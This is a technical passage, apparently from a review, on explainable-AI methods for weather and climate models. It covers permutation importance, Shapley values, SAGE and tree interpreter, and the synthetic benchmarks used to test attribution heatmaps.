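Lakshmanan and colleagues also developed the multi-pass method to deal with information shared between predictors. The backward version starts with a single-pass ranking and leaves the top predictor shuffled. It then shuffles each remaining predictor one at a time, leaves shuffled the one that reduces skill the most, and repeats the process with the rest. The forward version begins with every predictor shuffled and restores them one at a time, choosing at each step the one that recovers the most skill. Meteorologists mostly know these methods through *Making the black box more transparent* (McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the field to a range of explanation methods.

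The model with wind shear and two instability measures, A and B, gives these scores if every shuffled column uses the same permutation. A and B tie wherever they are compared, so the table's placement of A ahead of B is arbitrary.

| Method | Instability A | Instability B | Wind shear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Backward multi-pass | 0.5 (ranked 2nd) | 1.5 (ranked 3rd) | 1.28 (ranked 1st) |
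| Forward multi-pass | 1.5 (ranked 1st) | 0.5 (ranked 3rd) | 1.28 (ranked 2nd) |
| A and B shuffled as a group | 2 for the pair | | 1.28 |

Backward multi-pass can't correct the top of the list, because its first step is the single-pass result. It does give a warning sign, since shuffling B after A worsens the score by 1.5, three times as much as shuffling B alone. Forward multi-pass ranks A first, which is closer to the truth, but ranks B last although B is just as good a predictor. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I* (2022) advises using single-pass and multi-pass together. That seems right, provided the user treats a large gap between their results as a sign of correlated predictors and not as a reason to choose one ranking over the other.

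Multi-pass also takes a lot of computation. For the 91 predictors in the tutorial's severe wind model, a single pass takes 91 shuffles and a full backward multi-pass takes 4,186, not counting repeats to average out chance. Flora and colleagues point out in their 2022 comparison that the later steps are the least trustworthy, because they score the model on combinations of many predictors that are poorly represented in the data.

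### Impossible atmospheres

The severe wind model's predictors include both the temperature and the dewpoint at several heights. The dewpoint is the temperature at which cooling air becomes saturated, so it can't exceed the air temperature except during slight supersaturation. If a developer shuffles the dewpoint alone, a case with air at −10 °C may receive a dewpoint of 22 °C from a summer storm, which would mean the air held about nine times as much vapour as it can at saturation. Shuffling can also give the road model a warm road surface that has supposedly been below freezing for the past 24 hours. Neither model's training data included cases like these, so its outputs for them are unreliable, but they still count towards the importance score.

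Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depends on ten predictors with known coefficients, five of them equal to 1. They compared the case where all the predictors were independent with one where two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases, and repeated this 50 times. All three kinds of model ranked the predictors correctly when they were independent, but only the linear models did when two were correlated. The forests and networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three predictors with the same coefficient, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2.

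A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁, so the training cases lie along a diagonal, with both values high or both low. In the empty corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, some of a forest's trees predict the average from the region where both are high, and others predict the average from the region where both are low. Lowering x₂ while x₁ stays high therefore lowers the forest's prediction, and x₂ appears to matter. Shuffling moves a large share of the cases into these empty corners. Neural networks' predictions vary more from one training run to the next the further the inputs are from the training data, and Hooker and Mentch argue that these fluctuations also inflate the score.

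The studies that the tutorial cites found that correlation lowers single-pass scores, while Hooker and Mentch report that it raises them. Both can be true, because scores fall when correlated predictors share the same information, as A and B did, and rise when shuffling forces a flexible model to extrapolate. Both effects probably occur in a severe weather model with dozens of overlapping predictors, and the developer can't tell from the ranking which is larger for a given predictor.

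### Staying within real weather

One remedy is to shuffle conditionally, giving each storm a dewpoint only from storms with similar temperatures. Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests in 2008. In a linear model, a predictor's score becomes 2β² times the variance that the other predictors can't account for. For A and B, with their correlation of 0.99, that variance is about 0.02, so each scores 0.01. Both now look useless, which is correct in the narrow sense that each adds almost nothing once the other is there, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that instability doesn't matter.

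Conditional shuffling also requires a good estimate of how the predictors vary together, which is hard to get for 91 of them. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, make the strongest claim, that unrestricted shuffling is flawed in any non-trivial setting. Their alternatives include a conditional measure and knockoffs, which are synthetic predictors that imitate a real predictor's correlations with the others but carry no extra information about the outcome. In weather forecasting, *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a conditional measure for predictors that are themselves ensembles, to show which aspect of the ensemble's variability the network depends on.

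Another remedy is to remove a predictor, or shuffle it in the training data, then fit a new model and compares its skill with the original's. This avoids testing a model on impossible atmospheres. Hooker and Mentch tried it on a public dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, where a random forest's standard importance measure ranked temperature highly. After retraining, temperature looked quite unimportant, presumably because other predictors could take its place. But retraining measures how well a model can do without a predictor, not how much the original model relies on it. If the original model relies entirely on A, it will fail when A's data feed breaks, even if a retrained model could have used B instead.

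The third option is to shuffle related predictors as a group, which keeps their relationship with each other and breaks only the link to everything else. In the 2022 comparison, Flora and colleagues sorted the predictors of their tornado, hail and wind models into groups describing the storm itself, its environment, and the shape of its track. They measured how much skill the model lost when one group was shuffled, and how much it kept when all the other groups were shuffled instead. The storm group mattered most by both measures. Shuffling the environment group reduced skill considerably, but that group contributed little by itself. A meteorologist would expect this, since instability and shear are conditions for a severe storm but don't show that one is under way.

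Grouping is probably the most practical of these remedies, although someone has to choose the groups and some impossible combinations between them remain. Group scores can also distinguish pairs of predictors that single scores can't. A and B each score 0.5 alone and 2 together, whereas two independent predictors, both with a coefficient of 0.5, each score 0.5 alone and 1 together.

### Shapley values

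A Shapley value answers a local question, such as what each predictor contributed to this storm's 60 per cent. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who cooperate. The predictors are the players, and the payout is the difference between this forecast and the model's average forecast. For M predictors, averaging the contribution of predictor j over all the orders in which they could join gives

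φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of predictors that doesn't include j, |S| is the number of predictors in it, and v(S) is the model's forecast given only the predictors in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With three predictors, the fraction is 1/3 when j comes first, 1/6 for each predictor that could come alone before j, and 1/3 when j comes last.

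Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that make this division attractive. The contributions add up to the whole difference. Two predictors that add the same amount to every set of the other predictors get equal credit. A predictor that adds nothing to any set gets no credit. If the payouts of one game are the sum of the payouts of two others, its Shapley values are also the sum of theirs. Shapley values are the only division with all four properties.

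Exact Shapley values require a calculation for every set of predictors, and the number of sets doubles with each added predictor. Thirty predictors, as in the road model, make more than a billion sets. Aas and colleagues consider exact calculation impractical beyond about ten predictors, apart from special cases such as tree-based models, which have fast algorithms. In other cases, software samples some of the sets or orders. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced, is now common in meteorology. The 2024 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* lists studies that use it on models of heavy rain, severe weather, pre-monsoon thunderstorms and the rapid intensification of tropical cyclones.

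### Marginal and conditional versions

The formula doesn't define v(S), and a model can't run with a predictor missing, so the missing predictors need values. The marginal version takes these values from randomly chosen cases, ignoring what is known about the case being explained. The conditional version takes them from cases with similar values of the known predictors. The two versions agree when predictors are independent but can give very different results when predictors are correlated.

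For example, a model might compute f = x₁ and ignore its other input, x₂. Both inputs are standardised and normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9, and in today's storm both equal 2. The model therefore forecasts 2, compared with an average forecast of 0, so the Shapley values of the two inputs must sum to 2.

In the marginal version, knowing x₁ gives a forecast of 2. Knowing only x₂ gives 0, because the software draws x₁ at random from values that average 0. So x₁ adds 2 whether it comes first or second, x₂ adds nothing either way, and the Shapley values are (2, 0).

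In the conditional version, if only x₂ = 2 is known, the expected value of x₁ is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If x₁ comes first, it adds 2 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it adds 1.8 and x₁ adds the remaining 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives 1.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂, so x₂ gets nearly half of the credit even though the model never uses it.

Marginal Shapley values describe the model, while conditional values describe the information in the data. If x₁ and x₂ were exact duplicates, the conditional values would be (1, 1) for all three models x₁, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂. The marginal values would be (2, 0), (0, 2) and (4, −2), because they depend on each model's output for combinations of x₁ and x₂ that never occur.

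Researchers disagree about whether the conditional or marginal version of v(S) gives the right explanation, and the history of SHAP adds to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) conditionally, but their general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, approximates it with the marginal version by assuming that the predictors are independent. Aas and colleagues treat this as an error to fix. In one of their simulations, a linear model with three normally distributed predictors, Kernel SHAP was less accurate than every method they compared it with once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Because they measured accuracy against the conditional values, this result shows that Kernel SHAP estimates those values badly, which nobody really disputes, but not that they are the right target.

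Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the shortcut, the marginal average, is right and the conditional definition is wrong. They distinguish a predictor's value in the world from the number entered into the model. In the world, high x₂ usually comes with high x₁, but changing the number entered for x₂ doesn't change the one entered for x₁. Explaining the model means finding how its output responds to that change, and the marginal average is the correct calculation for this. They also prove that a predictor can have a non-zero conditional Shapley value when the model doesn't depend on it, as in the example above. This is a serious objection to treating conditional Shapley values as faithful explanations of the model.

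Hooker and Mentch's objection to shuffling also applies to marginal Shapley values. To find what the model would forecast from temperature alone, the software draws dewpoints from other days, including some that are impossible at the given temperature. This does no harm in the f = x₁ example because the model ignores x₂. A real forest uses both predictors, so part of its marginal Shapley values comes from its forecasts for impossible combinations of temperature and dewpoint.

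The conditional version avoids this only if it estimates the missing predictors well. Aas and colleagues tried both assuming a normal distribution and, separately, weighting the training cases by their similarity to the current one. Weighting by similarity worked well when up to about three predictors were known, and the normal distribution did better beyond that. Severe weather predictors don't follow normal distributions very well (instability is zero on many days), so the estimates may be poorest for the storms that matter.

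*Revealing the drivers of turbulence anisotropy over flat and complex terrain* (2025) uses both permutation importance and SHAP and reports that their rankings are generally consistent for the most important variables. This agreement is some reassurance that the rankings don't reflect random noise. It is less reassuring about correlation, which could distort both rankings in similar ways because single-pass shuffling and the common forms of SHAP both break the links between predictors.

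### SAGE

SAGE, which Ian Covert and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the Shapley formula to a model's skill instead of a single forecast. It divides the model's reduction in error, compared with always forecasting the average, among the predictors to produce a global ranking. Like most SHAP software, it replaces withheld predictors with values drawn from their marginal distribution, which ignores their correlation with the remaining predictors.

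Suppose the model with two instability measures, A and B, and shear makes perfect forecasts. Always forecasting the average would give a squared error of 1.64, of which 1 comes from instability and 0.64 from shear. If A is added first, it removes 0.75 of the error and B then removes 0.25. If B is added first, these amounts swap, so A and B each get about 0.5, and shear gets 0.64. Shear still ranks first, as it did with single-pass shuffling. But SAGE values add up, so a reader can combine A and B to get 1.0 for instability against 0.64 for shear. Adding the single-pass scores gives 1.0 for instability against 1.28 for shear, which is the wrong order.

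The tutorial's lightning model is a neural network that predicts whether a storm image contains lightning. Its 36 predictors are nine percentiles of each of three satellite channels and one radar variable, and many of them nearly repeat each other. One predictor, based on the coldest areas in the water vapour channel, ranked eighth by SHAP and last by SAGE, with a negative value. For this predictor, the network had learned the opposite of the relationship in the data, apparently to offset the effect of correlated predictors. This helped when those predictors were present, but when SAGE removed them, the predictor made the forecasts worse. When Flora and colleagues added up the values by group, the infrared channel was the most important group, although the most important single predictor was the radar variable's maximum.

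In a sense, the network represented the physics of water vapour backwards, but only in one of 36 numbers that it used together. A forecaster who saw only the individual SHAP values might have concluded that it had the physics backwards overall. The group values don't mislead in this way, but they would hide a real error in one member of the group.

### Tree interpreter

Tree interpreter, which works only on decision trees and forests, explains a prediction by following the case's path through each tree. At each node on the path, the event occurred in some proportion of the training cases that reached it. The method starts from the proportion at the top of the tree and credits each change in it along the path to the predictor used for that split. For a forest, it averages the credits over the trees.

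In a hypothetical set of 600 storms, 100 had both high instability and strong shear, 100 had only high instability, 200 had only strong shear and 200 had neither. Hail fell from 60 of the storms with both and from none of the others. A decision tree therefore starts with a hail probability of 10 per cent. If it splits on instability first, the probability for a storm with both rises to 30 per cent, and then to 60 per cent after the shear split, so instability is credited with 20 percentage points and shear with 30. If it splits on shear first, the probability rises to 20 per cent and then to 60, so shear is credited with 10 points and instability with 40.

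Both trees give every storm the same forecast, but the credit each predictor gets depends on which one the tree splits on first. The earlier split gets less credit in this example. The tutorial describes this as a known fault of the method, which can give too little weight to predictors near the top of a tree. Averaging over both orders, as a Shapley value does, gives instability 30 points and shear 20. A forest mixes the orders to some extent because its trees grow differently, but the two orders may not appear equally often.

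Correlated predictors also make the credit each one receives partly arbitrary. Once a tree has split on one instability measure, splitting on a near-duplicate adds little, so the credit goes to whichever measure the tree happened to use. In 2022 Flora and colleagues recommended further work on the tree interpreter method because it was fast and gave results similar to SHAP for how each predictor affects the output. By their 2024 tutorial they considered it unnecessary, since exact Shapley values for trees now take a similar time to compute.

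### What the impossibility results prove

Several proofs show that no new method can settle all these problems with correlated predictors, although the proofs rule out less than people often assume.

The simplest case is a duplicated predictor. Suppose a method must satisfy three requirements: the contributions add up to the forecast minus the average, a predictor that the model ignores gets nothing, and two predictors with identical information get equal credit. Take f = x₁, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, both equal 2, and their average is 0. The model ignores x₂, so x₂ gets 0, and equal credit means x₁ gets 0 too. But the contributions have to add up to 2, so no method can meet all three requirements. The marginal version can violate equal credit for duplicates, and the conditional version can give credit to ignored predictors. Shapley's uniqueness proof doesn't help, because it applies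 only after someone has chosen v(S).

A predictor's attribution doesn't show how the forecast would change if the predictor changed. Suppose a hail model's only predictor is instability, and the model gives a probability of 60 per cent for one storm and 10 per cent on average. If contributions have to add up to the difference, instability gets 50 percentage points, whether the model's curve is still rising at this storm's instability or has passed its peak and is falling. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a large positive value that more instability would raise the probability.

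In 2022 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general form of this result. For any reasonably flexible class of models, methods whose contributions add up and combine linearly, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing on questions such as whether a small rise in a predictor would raise the output.

The proof shows that a flexible class of models contains some for which the inference fails, but not that it fails for a particular hail model. In a linear model the inference always succeeds, because dividing a contribution by the predictor's distance from its average gives the coefficient. In a smooth, nearly linear model, it may succeed almost as reliably. A developer can still test directly whether more instability would raise the probability by raising the instability and running the model again. This takes one extra run per question and doesn't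 require a theory of how to assign credit to predictors. The proof doesn't address whether a contribution chart helps forecasters notice a bad forecast.

### Which version for whom

A developer looking for faults should mostly use marginal values, because she wants to know what the model does with its inputs. If the model gives weight to the hour of the day because hail reports are scarce at night, she needs the hour of the day to get the credit. Conditional values could give some of that credit to surface temperature, which falls at night, and make the fault look like a physical relationship. Marginal values also show which data feeds the model can't do without. Flora and colleagues have used charts of SHAP values to find unit errors in experimental severe weather models. In their illustration, a road model gives northern Michigan a 40 per cent chance of ice in weather that should make it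 nearly certain. The chart shows surface temperature lowering the probability by eight percentage points, and the temperature the model received turns out to be 29 °C.

The better choice for a forecaster is less clear because it depends on her question. If she asks which features of this storm go with a high probability of hail, the conditional values come closer to an answer. She works with real storms, in which moisture, instability and updraft strength rise together, so she doesn't need to know that a model would behave strangely in conditions that can't occur. The values (1.1, 0.9) show that both readings point to a strong storm. But if she discovers that the x₂ reading is faulty, the same values would lead her to discount the forecast by almost half, even though the model hasn't used x₂. She needs the marginal values, (2, 0), for that decision. She can't be expected to remember during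 a storm which version is on the screen.

For most forecasters, it is probably better to show groups of predictors, which avoids the question of how to divide credit within a group. The two versions divide the 2 units between x₁ and x₂ differently, but both give 2 to the pair. They agree on group totals when the groups are independent of each other and their effects add. Weather never quite meets that condition, since instability and shear both vary with the season and the region, but "instability", "shear" and "storm strength" come much closer to it than 91 separate predictors do. Three bars are also quicker to read than 91. A group can hide a faulty predictor, but this matters less to a forecaster on shift than to the developer, who can look at the full list.

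## Tests on synthetic climate data where the right answer is known

Worked examples with two inputs show how an explanation method can go wrong, but not how badly it performs on a network with hundreds of inputs. To measure that, researchers need predictions whose correct explanations they know. Weather archives don't provide any, so several groups have created synthetic prediction problems with known explanations.

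### Why photographs can't settle it

Computer scientists usually test heatmap methods on labelled photographs. When a network labels a picture "cat", for example, they check whether the heatmap highlights the ears and nose. This shows only whether the heatmap matches where a person would look. If the network recognised the cat from the sofa behind it, a faithful heatmap would highlight the sofa and score badly. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes the same point about pictures of birds, where the bird's outline isn't a correct heatmap to compare against because the network may also be using the background.

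Another common test deletes pixels in the order that each method ranks them and records how fast the network's score falls. This checks the heatmap against the network rather than a person's expectations, but it can only rank the methods against each other. Suppose deleting one method's top 50 pixels lowers the probability of "cat" from 90 to 60 per cent, while deleting another's lowers it to 70. The first method ranks higher, but deleting some other set of 50 pixels might have lowered the probability to 10. Mamalakis and colleagues raise this objection in their 2021 paper, and they add that judging heatmaps by eye makes it easy for researchers to pick the examples that suit them.

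### A sum of 458 functions

Their solution was to invent a climate. The input is a map of monthly sea surface temperature anomalies on a coarse grid, with 458 ocean cells of 10 degrees by 10 degrees. They drew a million artificial maps at random, using the correlations between cells in real monthly observations, so that a warm cell in the eastern Pacific usually has warm neighbours. The output y stands for something like a region's climate, and they calculated it as a sum:

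y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + ... + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function Cᵢ depends only on the anomaly in one cell. It is a line that changes slope at five points and passes through zero, so average ocean temperatures give an average outcome. The slopes are random but similar in nearby cells. Because the slope changes, warm and cold anomalies can have unequal effects, as El Niño and La Niña do on rainfall outside the tropics.

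Because y is a sum of one function per cell, cell i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to a baseline of zero, and no rule is needed to divide the credit among cells. If one cell's function rises with a slope of 0.2 up to an anomaly of 1 and then falls with a slope of 0.1, an anomaly of 1.5 contributes 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, whatever the values in the other 457 cells.

Mamalakis and colleagues then trained a fully connected network (one in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below) on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, it explained slightly more than 99 per cent of the variance in y, compared with 65 per cent for a linear regression. They needed this near-perfect skill because the known answer describes the function and the heatmaps describe the network, so comparing them is fair only if the network and the function are nearly the same. This is also why they used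 a million monthly maps, equivalent to more than 83,000 years of data.

Each heatmap was scored by its correlation with the true map across the grid cells. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did worst, with average correlations close to zero. In one example, the gradient was negative over the eastern tropical Pacific, where the true contributions were positive. The calculation was correct, but the gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

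Input times gradient, integrated gradients, one-cell occlusion and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) tied for best, with average correlations of about 0.8 with the true contributions. The positive-only version of LRP did worse. In one example, it gave the whole Atlantic a positive contribution when the true one was negative. Even when Mamalakis and colleagues ignored the signs, its correlation with the truth was 0.58. The sign errors disappeared when they applied the rule to a linear model, which suggests that the problem gets worse as models become more complex. Deep Taylor decomposition, which gives similar maps to the positive-only rule, returned nothing when the prediction was negative, which rules it out for about half of all anomaly forecasts.

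Differences between the network and the true function must account for almost all of the gap between the four best methods' correlation of 0.8 and a perfect 1. For a sum of separate functions, integrated gradients and occlusion return exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), so their correlation would have been 1 if the network had learned the function perfectly. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of the variance in the true map unaccounted for, even though the network misses only 1 per cent of the variance in y. Both can be true because a little too much credit in one cell cancels a little too little in its neighbour when the contributions are summed to give y.

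This is even clearer with the linear regression. Input times gradient explains a linear model exactly, but its maps for the regression had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the truth, because the regression was a poor copy of the function. The score therefore depends on both the explanation method and the model. It is enough to identify a badly wrong method, such as treating the gradient as a contribution, but not to distinguish between good ones.

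Input times gradient can also be wrong here, even for a perfect network. In the cell with an anomaly of 1.5, it would multiply 1.5 by the local slope of −0.1 and give −0.15, which is the right size but the wrong sign. It tied with integrated gradients on this network, but might not on a model with sharper bends.

### Circles, squares and image networks

Radar and satellite models are usually convolutional networks, which the additive test didn't cover. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, built a separate test for them. They generated images of 65 by 65 pixels containing circular and square frames of random number, size and position, and trained a network to say which shape covered more area, as a stand-in for tasks such as picking out clouds or fronts. After training on 450,000 images, the network was right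 on just over 99 per cent of 50,000 new ones. Relative to a blank image, each pixel in a circle should count towards the answer "circles" and each pixel in a square against it.

A composite form of LRP, which uses the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected layers above them, performed best. Its correlation with the truth was about 0.8 to 0.9 in the example images, and it also scored highest across many other images. The positive-only rule alone was the worst of the attribution methods. One image had two squares covering 270 pixels and a circle covering 180. The network correctly classified it as "squares", and the circle should have counted against that classification, but the positive-only map showed all three shapes supporting it.

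| Method | Sum of 458 functions, average correlation | Circles and squares, correlation in example images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | about 0 | not comparable, since they measure sensitivity |
| Input times gradient | about 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Occlusion, one cell at a time | about 0.8 | not tested |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5 to 0.6 |
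| LRP, basic rule | about 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | below the basic rule | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| LRP, composite rule | not tested | 0.8 to 0.9 |

Noisy maps kept the methods in the middle of the table from ranking higher. The noise comes from gradient shattering, in which the gradients at neighbouring pixels become less correlated as a network gets deeper, until the map looks like static. When Mamalakis and colleagues trained a deeper network to count atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour) in climate simulations, the maps from input times gradient and integrated gradients were too noisy to interpret. Nobody knows the correct map in that case, even though experts had marked the rivers, because the network may use the weather around them.

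The correct answer is less certain for the circles and squares than for the sum. A single pixel is neither a circle nor a square, so its effect depends on the pixels around it, and a network could recognise a square mainly from its corners. The truth map still gives every pixel in a frame the same credit, which favours methods that produce smooth maps. Some apparent noise may accurately reflect a network that uses pixels unevenly. This doesn't affect the finding about wrong signs, because a circle can't reasonably count as evidence for "squares".

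The same study also tested a shift in the input values, similar to converting kelvin to degrees Celsius. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the frames 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer so that every prediction stayed the same. Deep SHAP and the gradient gave much the same maps as before. Input times gradient and the composite LRP rule gave very different ones. Both assign no credit to an input of zero, so the bodies of the frames went blank and mostly the outlines remained.

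The method with the best score on the original images failed when the units changed. Integrated gradients failed too, but only because the reference image was still all zeros. Setting the reference to −1 everywhere restores the original map, because the path then covers the same change as before. LRP users can't make this fix without modifying the method.

### One prediction, four maps

Both tests fixed the baseline in advance. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis and colleagues changed only the baseline. Their study has no built-in answer. It uses 80 simulations of 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. A small network receives a map of one year's temperatures from one simulation and predicts that year's global mean temperature averaged over all 80. Averaging removes each simulation's own El Niños, leaving mainly the effect of greenhouse gases and other outside influences. The network's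 average error was 0.068 °C on ten simulations not used in training.

For 2022 in one simulation, the network predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this one number with four baselines:

| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Main contributing regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | most of the globe from 55°S to 55°N, and part of Antarctica |
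| 1850–1880 average | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| 2070–2100 average | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

All four maps can be correct at once, because each explains how the prediction differs from that for a different baseline. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues think this is probably because the network is simple and the task nearly linear, so the agreement is weak evidence about larger models. But the effect of the baseline doesn't depend on that simplicity, because contributions that must add up to +15.4 can't match contributions that must add up to −0.3.

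The zero baseline is the default in much software, but it gives the least informative map here. Of the 15.4 °C for 2022, only 1.3 °C, about 8 per cent, was added since the nineteenth century, so the map mostly explains the 14.1 °C that was already there. The Himalayas matter a great deal in the comparison with 1850–1880 but hardly stand out in the zero-baseline map.

Two of the maps also show little contribution from regions where temperatures differ a lot. The Arctic has warmed more than most places since 1850–1880, yet it contributes very little to the +1.3 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there vary so much naturally that they are an unreliable guide to the global trend. The tropical Pacific differs strongly in the comparison with 2025 because of that year's El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern, but the maps don't highlight it. The network seems to have learned that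 such patterns come and go, as its developers intended. An expert judging the maps by plausibility might have rated them lower because of these regions, even though the network was treating them correctly.

### Ten networks with the same skill

The additive benchmark assumes that the network has learned the built-in function and not another that predicts equally well. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) tried to make that assumption fail in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. They used a very similar grid, with 460 ocean cells, and made nine versions of the artificial ocean with progressively stronger correlations between cells. They generated datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps for each version. They then trained ten networks on each dataset, 360 in all, with only the random starting weights differing within each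 set of ten.

For each test map, they correlated the heatmaps from the ten networks with one another to measure how much explanations of equally skilful models differ. They also correlated each heatmap with the truth. They used input times gradient and Kernel SHAP, with the plain gradient as a check. They dropped a fourth method, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, because its heatmaps showed almost no agreement with the truth.

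With only 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not lower the heatmaps' average agreement with the truth, and at first raised it, probably because an ocean whose cells vary together is easier to learn. But the agreement varied more in the more strongly correlated oceans, where some heatmaps were close to the truth and others were far from it. The ten networks also differed from one another in this way. With a million training maps, the variation nearly vanished and all ten networks gave heatmaps close to the truth.

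The spread widened sharply at the sixth of the nine oceans. In that ocean, under Krell and colleagues' recipe, two cells that are uncorrelated in the real ocean have a correlation of about 0.94. Neighbouring cells on a fine weather grid are often that strongly correlated, but distant parts of the real ocean are much less so, so the result probably matters more for detail within a storm than for differences between ocean basins. The 1,000-map case is the most realistic of the four for climate work, because monthly observations since 1850 would provide only about 2,100 maps.

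To test whether the disagreement came from the explanation methods or from the networks, Krell and colleagues set 50 random input cells to zero for each heatmap and recorded the change in the network's output. After 30 such trials, they checked whether the output changed most when the heatmap had assigned those cells the most importance. If correlated inputs had made the heatmaps less accurate, this match should have weakened as the correlation rose, but it stayed roughly level. They conclude that the heatmaps described the networks fairly well and that the networks themselves had learned different functions. The heatmaps can therefore help a developer who wants to know what her model does, but a scientist who uses them to learn about the ocean could get a different answer by retraining the network.

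The more closely the ten networks' heatmaps agreed with one another, the closer they were to the truth, in a roughly linear relationship. A developer who doesn't know the right answer can therefore retrain her model several times and distrust the heatmaps that change. But agreement doesn't show that the heatmaps are right if all the networks share the same faulty data. For example, ten hail models trained on the same sparse night-time reports would give matching explanations.

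Grouping cells into patches considerably improved the agreement between SHAP values and the known truth. Krell and colleagues compared patches from 1 by 1 up to 8 by 8 cells, and agreement rose most between single cells and 2 by 2 patches, so most of the disagreement seems to be between neighbouring cells. Grouping also makes the explanations less detailed. On this grid, a 2 by 2 patch near the equator is about 2,200 by 2,500 km, so a hail forecaster can't use these results to choose a patch size.

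They got almost the same result from running SHAP on whole patches as from adding up the values of single cells, and they take this as evidence that correlation wasn't harming SHAP's accuracy. The test is weaker than it looks, because the two calculations must agree for any model that simply adds up its inputs. The match shows that the networks had learned something close to a sum, as they should have, but it can't show how SHAP behaves when cells interact. The outcome may be quite different in that case. Krell's earlier paper *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* reports that explanations of FogNet, a convolutional network that predicts coastal fog, were highly sensitive to how the cells were grouped, and it recommends comparing several groupings instead of trusting one.

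### When inputs interact

Large hail needs instability and wind shear together, and either one alone does little. The simplest model of this is a product, f = a × b. With a = 2, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, the output is 6. Occlusion attributes 6 to each ingredient, because setting either one to zero makes the output zero. Input times gradient also attributes 6 to each, while integrated gradients and Shapley values attribute 3 to each. All four methods would be exactly right for a linear sum, but for this product they give two different answers, and the choice between them depends only on what the user wants to know.

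The additive benchmark has a known answer because it leaves out the situations in which the methods disagree. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledged that the sum may not represent more complex physical problems, and they planned to extend the benchmark, for example with functions based on differential equations.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, have tried something of this kind. They used the Lorenz system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 and that became the standard small example of chaos:

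dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The variables interact through the products xz and xy. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast all three variables 0.25 time units ahead, and its forecasts accounted for 99.99 per cent of the variance. They then used the equations to calculate the gradient that a perfect network would have, which is how much a small change in each starting value would change the forecast.

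Even with the equations known exactly, there was no single correct explanation. The same physics gave three references: the gradient itself (for saliency), the gradient multiplied by the starting values (for input times gradient and LRP), and the gradient averaged along a path from a baseline (for integrated gradients and Shapley values). Apart from positive-only LRP, the sizes of each method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for its own family, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. This supports choosing a method by the question it answers, and it means better knowledge of the atmosphere would not reveal a single true heatmap.

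Higgs and colleagues also found that accurate forecasts didn't guarantee physically accurate explanations. The Lorenz system circles in one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Small errors grow fast in the crossing region and slowly inside the lobes, so the network's forecasts were worse in the crossing region. Yet its explanations came closest to the physical references there. They reason that when errors hardly grow, a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well, so training does little to correct those sensitivities.

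Forecast error was only weakly correlated (0.23) with the measure of how unevenly small changes grow, so the relationship is a tendency across thousands of points and may not hold at any one of them. The result is also more about the network than the explanation methods. A saliency map that differs from the gradient of the equations still accurately describes a network that has learned different dynamics, so it is useful to a developer. A weather model could therefore forecast quiet days very well while its explanations for those days made little physical sense.

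### An answer about the data or about the model

In every test here except the baseline study, the researchers derived the correct explanation from the problem they had set, then treated it as the correct explanation for a network trained on that problem. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises this approach in tests on tabular data, because an answer defined without reference to the trained model may not match what the model does. *XAI-Units* (2025) similarly argues that such answers are trustworthy only for handcrafted models, whose weights researchers set themselves so that they know what the model computes.

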